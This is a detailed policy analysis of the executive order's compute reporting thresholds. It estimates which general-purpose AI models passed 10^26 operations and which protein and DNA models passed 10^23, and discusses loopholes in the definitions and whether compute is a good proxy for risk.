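The order did not specify whether the thresholds should go up or down, and there were good reasons for either. As more companies train large models, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including some whose models are no longer among the most capable. Raising the threshold would keep the group small. But developers also learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a model below the threshold may eventually match the abilities of earlier models above it. This is a reason to lower the threshold if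 the main concern is dangerous abilities.

BIS seems to have had a higher threshold in mind. In the Federal Register it predicted that more people and companies would be covered as AI advanced over the next few years, and that updates to the conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". Only a higher or narrower threshold would limit that number. But the remark comes from the analysis of small businesses, where the aim is to affect fewer companies, so it is weak evidence of how BIS would have weighed a smaller model with dangerous abilities.

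In the same document, BIS asked for comments on updated conditions. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but proposed raising the minimum network speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. It also specified that companies should calculate a cluster's speed without sparsity, a chip feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double the advertised speed. Both changes would have made it harder for a cluster to qualify.

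## Which general-purpose models exceeded 10^26, and when

xAI's Grok-3 was the first publicly released model estimated to exceed the general threshold. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump rescinded the order. But models cross the threshold during training, before they are released. xAI had finished most of Grok-3's training by early January, and OpenAI had probably taken GPT-4.5 past 10^26 operations in summer 2024.

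### The estimates

Almost every figure below is an outside estimate by Epoch AI. The table includes GPT-4 as a baseline.

| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and guesses about hardware | Low precision |
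| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26, later about 3 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and xAI's comparisons with earlier models | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, later about 4 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores, for the lower figure | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Preview only, April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High precision, but made during training |
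| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok-3 | Significant uncertainty |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 6 × 10^25 | Not stated | Not stated |

The figures marked "later" and the GPT-5 figure are secondhand. They come from *Power & grid demand*, a page on a data-center statistics site that displayed a copy of Epoch AI's database in June 2026. The site rounds each exponent to one decimal place, so its 10^26.5 for Grok-3 could be anything from 2.8 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26.

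Several well-known models are missing because there is no usable estimate of their training compute. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10^25 operations but gives no estimates. Gemini 2.0 Pro is the most important omission because Google released an experimental version in February 2025, before xAI released Grok-3 later that month. If Google used more than 10^26 operations to train Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok-3 was not the first model to exceed that threshold.

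### How Epoch AI estimated Grok-3

The institute's database lists Grok-3 at 4.64 × 10^26 in the table *Compute-intensive models*. As evidence, it cites a chain of comparisons xAI made between its models and GPT-4, and the time xAI spent training on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips.

GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. xAI said it trained Grok-2 with more compute than GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimated Grok-2's training compute at 2.96 × 10^25 operations. xAI also said that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok-2.

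15 × 2.96 × 10^25 ≈ 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to the published figure, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The reasoning is partly circular because Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 is itself partly based on the comparison with Grok-3. "More than GPT-4" also sets only a minimum for Grok-2. If Grok-2 used only as much compute as GPT-4, fifteen times that amount is 3.2 × 10^26.

Calculating from the hardware is a firmer check. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, perform about 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day.

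4.64 × 10^26 ÷ 3.4 × 10^24 per day ≈ 136 days

That is a plausible length for a large training run. A cluster of this size passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so to keep Grok-3 under the threshold, xAI would have had to stop training within a month or leave most of its chips idle.

xAI's own multiplier varied. Musk wrote on X that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a blogger's notes on the launch event, gives the range as 10 to 15 times. The lower multiplier makes the total 3.0 × 10^26, which is near the revised figure in the 2026 copy of the database.

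Both multipliers could be right if Musk was describing only pretraining and the higher one included later training. In the about six weeks between the end of pretraining and the release, the whole cluster could have performed another 1.4 × 10^26 operations, nearly five times Grok-2's total. There is no direct evidence that xAI used the cluster this way, and imprecise remarks at a product launch are a simpler explanation.

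The number of chips is also uncertain. R&D World reports that xAI doubled the cluster to roughly 200,000 chips in a second construction phase. If xAI used some of the new chips to train Grok-3, the total would be higher.

*Compute-intensive models* grades the estimate "Confident", meaning within a factor of 3. The lower end of that range is 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. With the revised figure of about 3.2 × 10^26, the lower end is almost exactly at the threshold. Even so, a total below 10^26 would be hard to reconcile with the size of the cluster.

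### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated from the model's benchmark scores that training it took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the threshold. However, Epoch AI's evidence about the hardware suggests a total several times higher.

That evidence comes from an analysis of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it knew more about these than about the number of operations. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

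The analysis converts these figures into dollars, but they convert into operations just as easily. At 40% utilization in 16-bit format:

40,000 chips for 90 days ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 chips for 165 days ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Even the smaller total is above the threshold, though at 30% utilization it drops to 9.2 × 10^25, just below. GPT-4.5 would therefore have stayed under the threshold only if OpenAI had used a small cluster for a short run with poor utilization, which is possible but unlikely. *Power & grid demand* gives a figure of about 4 × 10^26, well inside the range.

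Cost gives a rougher check. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) uses an illustrative figure of around $200 million for the pretraining of GPT-4.5. At $2 per H100-hour, the going rate at the time, that buys 100 million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. A note to the same article gives a higher estimate, slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. On the same assumptions, $500 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 operations.

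The benchmark method gave such a low figure because it assumes that a model turns compute into benchmark scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. GPT-4.5 was apparently less efficient, so the method underestimated its compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model.

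The two estimates do not strongly conflict. The benchmark method can be off by a factor of 5, so its estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 could be as high as 3.2 × 10^26. The hardware evidence is better, so GPT-4.5 probably crossed 10^26.

### Why GPT-5 probably stayed below

Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Previously, OpenAI had used around 100 times more compute each time the whole number in the name went up. The finding depends on the higher estimate for GPT-4.5, because the old benchmark figure of 6.4 × 10^25 is almost the same as the 10^25.8 (about 6.3 × 10^25) that the 2026 copy of the database gives for GPT-5.

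The reason is that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made additional post-training more effective. Epoch AI estimates, roughly and from limited data, that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of ten and keep the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training.

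OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the high-quality data and the compute for experiments, which need more compute on a larger model. It also thinks competition discouraged OpenAI from waiting. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, but the explanation fits what OpenAI released.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had a larger model write training data for GPT-5, the broad count that Casper and colleagues proposed would give a higher total, perhaps above 10^26. But GPT-5 was below the threshold on the most natural reading of the order.

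### Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is the weakest of those above 10^26. Epoch AI had no information about the model's size, data or hardware. It reasoned that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations, that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up successor, and that Opus 4 was larger still and perhaps comparable with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. From this it estimated a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with a point estimate of 1.5 × 10^26.

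The threshold is inside that range, so Opus 4 may well have crossed it, but no one outside Anthropic can say so with confidence. *Power & grid demand* does not include Opus 4 in its list of the largest training runs, where a figure of 1.5 × 10^26 would have put it fourth.

Grok 4 is a clearer case of a model exceeding 10^26 operations, although its exact total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it. Epoch based this on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up, so any error in the Grok 3 figures carries over to Grok 4. Epoch also warned that xAI's public statements are often vague.

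At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 operations. Unless xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format, the usual estimate of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilization, which is higher than most large runs achieve. At 30 to 50% utilization, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26. All of these figures are well above the threshold. Transformer mentions a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 operations, but calls it dubious and notes other estimates closer to 10^26.

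### Did any model cross while the order was in force?

Going by release dates, probably no model exceeded 10^26 operations while the order was in force. The largest estimate for any model released in that period is 5.0 × 10^25, half the threshold, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google announced it on 6 December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra is an uncertain case, however. *Compute-intensive models* grades its estimate "Speculative", meaning it could be about 30 times too high or too low. The entry lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilization, they would have needed almost five months to reach 10^26 operations. Google could have trained for that long, but the estimate assumes less training.

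OpenAI's 2024 releases were probably below the threshold too. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 operations. It presumes that OpenAI built its reasoning models on GPT-4o or its smaller version and added at most 30% to the compute, which would put them at no more than 6.5 × 10^25. The range for Sora Turbo, a video generator released in December 2024, runs from 10^24 to 10^26, so it would have reached the threshold only at the very top of that range.

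The order also covered unreleased models. Based on training dates rather than release dates, two runs appear to have passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. The table's dates for passing the threshold assume 40% utilization and steady use of the whole cluster.

| | GPT-4.5 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run began | Probably May 2024 | Late August to early October 2024 |
| Passed 10^26 operations | About June to mid-August 2024 | Late September to early November 2024 |
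| Main training run ended | Probably September 2024 | Early January 2025 |
| Released | February 2025 | 17 February 2025 |

Epoch AI estimated the start and end dates of GPT-4.5's training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have passed 10^26 operations after 29 days, and one of 40,000 after 73 days. The only Grok-3 date from xAI is the end of pretraining, reported in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. The other dates are calculated backward from it, assuming a run of either 3.0 × 10^26 or 4.64 × 10^26 operations.

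xAI continued training Grok-3 after pretraining. The same notes on the Grok-3 launch describe the model as still improving daily after early January, so xAI may have been post-training it on the day Trump rescinded the order. This doesn't affect whether Grok-3 crossed the threshold, because pretraining alone had taken it past 10^26.

The evidence that a model crossed 10^26 before the order was revoked in January 2025 is strong for Grok-3 and fairly strong for GPT-4.5. Defending the claim that none did would require showing that xAI used its cluster for less than a month's worth of work before January and that OpenAI's run was at the bottom of every estimated range. No *released* model is known to have crossed the threshold before the revocation.

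In September 2024, BIS said that all or virtually all models in use were below the threshold. This was probably right, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had probably passed 10^26 operations in training a model at least a month earlier, so at least one company probably already had a model above the threshold.

### The outcome against the forecasts

Grok-3 came out 476 days after the order was signed and 28 days after it was rescinded. The faster growth rates available in October 2023 had implied that a model would cross 10^26 in April or May 2024, nine or ten months before Grok-3's release.

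Even so, Grok-3 was about as large as the same kind of forecast would have predicted for its release date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year for the largest training runs. Grok-3 appeared 1.93 years after GPT-4.

2.1 × 10^25 × 4.6^1.93 ≈ 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The original estimate for Grok-3 is slightly above this figure, and the revised estimate is slightly below it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts the growth rate for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which would raise the figure to 4.7 × 10^26.

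Training compute grows in jumps, so the first model to exceed 10^26 could do so later than the trend line and still be on trend. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was close to the trend line when it was released in December 2023. The line passed 10^26 around the end of March 2024, but no model released in the fourteen months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra is known to have used more compute. Then Grok-3 used six to nine times as much. A growth rate fitted to many models can predict roughly how much compute the largest training run will use in a given year, but it is a poor guide to the month in which a model will pass a particular threshold.

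Part of the delay was probably due to the number of chips required. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, a developer needs about 32,500 H100s. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, an older chip about a third as fast, so the cluster was equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Reaching the threshold in 90 days therefore took about four times as much hardware. The rest of the delay was the time between training and release. If Epoch AI has the dates right, OpenAI began training GPT-4.5 in the same month that the faster forecast predicted a model of that size would be released.

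Paul Scharre's slower growth rate, a doubling every ten months, implied that the largest model would reach 10^26 operations in February 2025. Grok-3 was released that month, but the match was partly luck, because Grok-3 used three to five times that much training compute.

### The count by September 2026

A 22 September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question about when a model will reach 10^27, gave the same model and figure a year earlier. If the largest training runs had grown 4.6 times a year since GPT-4, the largest model of September 2026 would have taken about 4.5 × 10^27 operations, nine times as many as Grok 4.

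In June 2026, *Power & grid demand* showed only three known models above the threshold: Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth if the speculative estimate of its training compute is right. The page lists the eight largest training runs on record, none of which is a 2026 model from xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

Epoch AI had expected many more. In May 2025 it projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations, under three scenarios.

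| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The institute projected the size of the largest training run in each future year by extending the trends in spending on the largest cluster, computing power per dollar and length of training. It assumed that other models would be spread below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, adjusted for the number of developers near the frontier. It then drew a number of models from that distribution for each year and counted those above the threshold. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off once companies finish the clusters they were already building, and only one or two developers keep up.

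With about three months of 2026 left, the known total is three or four, far below even the conservative figure. This gap does not show that the projection was off by that much. Epoch AI projected the number of publicly known models that meet its standard of notability, and it built the trend from models with compute estimates, which in 2023 were 44 of the 70 notable models. If developers disclose less than they used to, some models above the threshold will be missing from the count.

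Developers have mostly not disclosed training compute for closed models released in 2026. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A year earlier, before the model existed, Epoch AI had predicted that a model called GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, which would put it well above the threshold. The September summary still has Grok 4 at the top and gives no figure to check that prediction against.

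The true count may be higher than four, because large developers now have enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and 32,500 H100s, enough for such a run, would have been a small share of them. The largest data center listed in Epoch AI's dashboard has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which could pass the threshold in about two days at 40% utilization if a developer could use all of it for one run. Six undisclosed models would bring the total to ten, the number in the conservative scenario, and five large developers could have produced six without much difficulty.

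GPT-5 is a reason not to assume that general-purpose models exceeded 10^26 operations. OpenAI had the chips to train a larger model but chose a smaller one. Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. The institute expected developers to start using more, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute. At that point, reinforcement learning alone could push a model past 10^26.

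Epoch AI counts a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, so a developer that pretrains once and releases several improved versions adds one to the count. The order had no such rule, and someone counting each version separately could reach a higher total from the same training runs.

In comments to Transformer, You said he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027. He said such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, probably more, and that tying up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving users. The RAND question remains open until June 2027. It will be resolved by a developer's own statement if there is one, otherwise by Epoch AI's estimates, and if neither is available, by consulting experts.

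## The 10^23 threshold for models trained on biological sequences

Officials aimed the general threshold at future models, but at least one existing model had already passed the biological threshold of 10^23 operations when Biden signed the order. By the end of June 2023, researchers at the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap and Tsinghua University had trained a protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, with about six times that much computation. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a January 2024 study of nearly a hundred such models.

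### What the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. They write DNA and RNA the same way, using four letters. A biological sequence model learns from millions or billions of these strings, much as a language model learns from text. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes one training method, masked language modeling, in which the model predicts hidden letters in a sequence.

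Researchers can use what the model has learned for other tasks. Some models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, while others propose new proteins, estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* credits such tools with contributing to vaccine development and cancer therapy.

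The American company EvolutionaryScale used its protein model ESM3 to design new versions of a fluorescent protein found in jellyfish, according to the launch announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*. The developers made 96 of the designs in the laboratory, and one glowed dimly and was unlike any known protein. Starting from that one, the model produced 96 more designs, several of them about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. The brightest was only 58% similar to its closest known relative.

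### Why the threshold was a thousand times lower

The order gives no reason for the lower figure. Section 4.4 required the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including risks from generative models trained on biological data. The White House therefore set the threshold before it had the study's results.

The most obvious reason for the lower threshold is that these models use less compute. xTrimoPGLM took roughly as much as GPT-3 had three years earlier, which is less than 1/150 of 10^26 operations. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the biosecurity organization SecureBio argued for covering such models on the grounds that specialized biological design tools, and not only general foundation models, could increase the harm a skilled attacker could do.

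This explains why the figure had to be lower, but not why it was 10^23. The general threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute. The same margin above xTrimoPGLM would have given a biological threshold of about 3 × 10^24. Officials may have been thinking of American models instead. Meta's ESM-2, one of the largest of these, was probably trained with slightly less than 10^23 operations, so the threshold would have excluded it and covered its successor. That fits the approach officials described for the general threshold, though 10^23 may have been just a convenient round number.

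A threshold this low was within reach of universities. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000. Epoch AI's 2026 report *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. But the order's duty to report models, unlike its duty to report clusters, applied only to "companies". Read literally, the order did not require a university to report a model it trained above the threshold. BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions, but it did not cover biological models.

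### "Primarily biological sequence data"

The threshold applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", a phrase the order does not define. Epoch AI takes "primarily" to mean a majority. Even under that reading, the share of biological data can depend on how a developer divides it into tokens. If a model is trained on 500 billion tokens of text and 900 billion letters of DNA, 64% of the tokens are biological when each letter is a token, but only 38% are when the developer groups the letters in threes.

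Galactica-120B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein and gene databases. Epoch AI thinks the model probably fell outside the biological threshold because most of its training data came from other sources.

A much larger model could have avoided the reporting requirement in the same way. Epoch AI calculated that the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, at about 200 amino acids each, come to 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens, so its developer could include every known protein and still train it mainly on text. About 14% of the training, or 1.4 × 10^24 operations, would be on proteins. That is more than EvolutionaryScale used to train ESM3, yet the model would have been below the general threshold and outside the biological one. Epoch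 AI warned that such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller models trained only on biology.

How the threshold applies is less clear when a developer trains a general language model further on biological sequences. For example, a company might take a model trained on text with 10^24 operations and train it on proteins with another 2 × 10^23. If the model's whole training history counts, most of the data is text and the model falls outside the threshold. If only the second stage counts, all the data is biological and the total is twice the threshold. The order's wording, "any model that was trained", favors counting the whole history, but this lets a developer avoid reporting by starting from a text model. Newer models make the distinction harder to draw. *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines language, protein sequences and protein structures in a single model.

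The word "sequence" leaves it unclear whether the threshold covers structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which takes sequences as input but learns to predict the positions of atoms. Epoch AI's 2024 study includes structure predictors among biological sequence models. But *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a proposal for regulating biological models, refers to "biological sequence and/or structure data", and the White House could have used similar wording if it wanted to cover both. The better reading seems to be that the threshold covers AlphaFold 3, because each protein structure it learns from comes with a sequence, but Google DeepMind could reasonably have argued otherwise.

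EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on protein structures and descriptions of protein function as well as sequences. The company lists 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training data, and the launch announcement mentions only hundreds of millions of synthetic additions, such as predicted structures. Most of the proteins therefore probably had no structure attached, and sequences probably still made up most of the data.

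Models that design small drug molecules were mostly outside the threshold because they often learn from databases of chemical compounds rather than biological sequences. *Foundation Models for AI-enabled Biological Design* (Moldwin and Shehu, 2025) treats this as a separate task from designing proteins or genomes. The order defines a broader term, "omics", which includes the small molecules in a cell, but does not use it in the threshold. This counts against Tim Fist's suggestion that the threshold was aimed partly at drug-discovery systems, since many of them do not learn from sequences.

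### The dual-use definition

ESM3's largest version has 98 billion parameters, which satisfies the order's requirement of "at least tens of billions" for a dual-use foundation model, but it is doubtful whether it meets the rest of the definition. Its training data are varied but entirely biological, and it could be argued either way whether designing proteins and predicting their structures make up a "wide range of contexts". Most biological models are too small to meet the definition, since those in Epoch AI's 2026 database typically have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. This is another reason to read the biological threshold as applying even to models that don't meet the definition.

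The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem but no separate biological threshold to solve it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 took more than 10^23 operations to train, but it does not meet the second condition if "language" means human language. The Act lists biological sequences among the factors for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, but only general-purpose models can be classified that way.

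### Which models passed 10^23

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, report that their model has 100 billion parameters and that they trained it on one trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The dataset contained only about 200 billion amino acids, so the model went through it about five times.

The hardware provides a check on the estimate of 6 × 10^23 operations. The developers used 768 of NVIDIA's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. Each has a 16-bit peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations in those 163 days. The estimate therefore implies utilization of 18%, which is low for a large run. The chips may have been idle part of the time, or the developers may have done more training than the formula counts. Epoch AI notes that a preprint from July 2023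 described training as still under way. Neither explanation would bring the total below 10^23. At a steady pace, the model would have passed the threshold in mid-February 2023, more than eight months before Biden signed the order.

AZoLifeSciences' *BioMap Unveils a Life Science Leaderboard to Compare AI Models* (2023) publicly described a 100-billion-parameter version of the model on 1 August. BioMap probably did not have to report the model to the US government. Epoch AI describes the company as based in China, and the order relied on a law about American industry. However, a note in the paper by Chen and colleagues places BioMap Research in California. If an American subsidiary held the model's weights, the government could have argued that the subsidiary had to report them, even though the training was over.

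Meta's ESM-2 is the closest model below the threshold. Its largest version has 15 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues say Meta trained it on one trillion tokens, which gives 9 × 10^22 operations. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* says ESM3 used roughly 25 times as many operations as ESM-2, which implies about 4 × 10^22 for ESM-2. Both figures are below 10^23, but ESM-2 would have crossed the threshold if its actual total were about 11% above the higher figure.

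ESM3 is the clearest case of an American model above the threshold. According to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* (2024), EvolutionaryScale launched it from New York on 25 June 2024, while the order was in force. The company gives ESM3's training compute as about 10^24 operations, and Qureshi and colleagues give a more exact 1.07 × 10^24. The formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23 for 98 billion parameters and the company's 771 billion "unique" tokens. The model was probably trained on the data more than once, since about 2.4 passes would account for the difference.

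Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly assign that compute to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. A model of that size would have needed about 127 trillion tokens to use that much compute. With 1.8 trillion tokens, the number implied for the largest version, it would have used about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, so it probably fell well below the threshold. The smallest version is also the only one that people can download and run themselves. EvolutionaryScale offered the larger versions, including the one the threshold covered, through an online service with safety filters.

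The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after Trump rescinded the order. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on DNA. A model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after about 420 billion tokens, little more than half the number of unique tokens in ESM3's training data, so Evo 2 almost certainly crossed the threshold. Its developers were probably training it while the order was in force, but a nonprofit might not have counted as a "company" under the order.

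| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Could a US duty have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 15B | Meta, US | 2022 | 4 to 9 × 10^22 | No, if the estimates are right |
| Galactica-120B | Meta, US | 2022 | Above 10^23 | Probably not, because most of its data was not biological |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua, China | Trained January to June 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | Probably not |
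| ESM3, 98B | EvolutionaryScale, US | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |
| ESM3, 1.4B | EvolutionaryScale, US | June 2024 | About 1.5 × 10^22, if trained on as many tokens as the largest version | No |
| Evo 2, 40B | Arc Institute, US | February 2025 | Almost certainly above 10^23 | Possibly, during training |

A model's size alone does not always show whether it crossed the threshold. *NFEmbed*, a paper that uses ESM C to study nitrogen-fixing enzymes, reports that this model family, from the same team as ESM3, has up to 6 billion parameters. The largest version would cross the threshold only if its developers trained it on more than 2.8 trillion tokens, about two passes through all known proteins.

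In January 2024, it was reasonable to expect many more models to cross the threshold. Epoch AI found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of it, and training compute for biological models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over the previous six years. If growth had continued at even the lower rate, the largest biological model would have used about 3 × 10^26 operations by mid-2026, which would also exceed the general threshold.

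In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov looked at more than 360 models in 2025 and found that training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021, after which growth slowed. The highest reported figures in Epoch AI's 2026 database are still around 10^24 operations. But only a small subset of the models have compute estimates, and the database has little information on models that drug companies build in-house.

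### The separate survey

When BIS proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024, it left biological models out. The notice says only that models above the order's lower threshold "will be addressed in a separate survey". It does not explain the decision, list any of the survey's questions or give a date for it. BIS had already sent a survey to developers of dual-use models in January 2024 without first writing a new regulation, and could run this one the same way.

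There were practical reasons to separate the two. The proposed rule's questions were about dual-use foundation models, and many would have made little sense to a laboratory with a protein model. BIS had also certified that the rule would affect only well-resourced technology companies. That claim would have been harder to defend if the rule had covered anyone able to spend $140,000 on computing.

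The order's biological threshold still applied, because the proposal did not define new conditions for these models. But their developers would not have had to file the proposed quarterly notifications, and Trump rescinded the order about four months after BIS promised the survey.

### Whether compute tracks risk

In a 2026 report, Epoch AI was skeptical about measuring biological models by their compute. It suggested that the supply and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute "might be even less relevant" to abilities that someone could misuse. Its researchers searched for papers on models released since September 2024, found about 34,000 candidates and used language models to narrow them to 1,196 models. They checked 72 notable ones by hand. The survey was broad, but the researchers did not test whether models trained with more compute are more dangerous,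 so the remark about misuse is an informed opinion.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence on ordinary scientific tasks. They compared models of different sizes and found that multiplying compute by a given factor improved performance by a roughly constant amount. As xTrimoPGLM trained, its performance rose gradually on 44% of tasks, jumped suddenly on 28% and followed a less regular path on 16%. On the other 12%, which would be only about two of the 18 tasks in the main benchmark, additional compute may have made the model worse. A version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters came much closer to the largest models on simpler tasks than on difficult ones.

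More compute therefore usually produces a better protein model, but a regulator cannot use this to predict a particular model's abilities. The benchmarks measured skills such as predicting a protein's stability, not the ability to cause harm. ESM3's developers found that larger versions solved harder design problems. This supports using compute as a rough guide, though they were describing their own product.

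Qureshi and colleagues want stricter oversight of biological models. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, and argued that help with several steps raises the overall chance of success. They call their assessment subjective and did not test the model. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

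Their argument supports regulating biological models, but not using compute to decide which ones. They focused on the smallest version of ESM3 because it would be the easiest for an attacker to run, and they say all three versions have the same core functions. If they are right, the 10^23 threshold was too high to cover the version that worried them most. A threshold of 10^22 would have covered that version, if the estimate above is correct, but also many ordinary academic models.

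Fine-tuning makes compute even less informative. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database started from an existing model, 58 of them from a version of ESM-2. A laboratory can therefore use very little compute of its own to build a specialized tool from a base model that was probably just below the threshold.

*AI and biosecurity* proposes a different test. Regulators would initially oversee models trained with very large amounts of compute (for example, more than 10^26 operations) on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible. No model in the table above comes close to 10^26, so in practice nearly all the models overseen would be those that meet the second condition. That condition is probably a better guide to danger than a compute threshold, but it is much harder to apply,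 because officials would have to decide which data are sensitive and find out who is using them.

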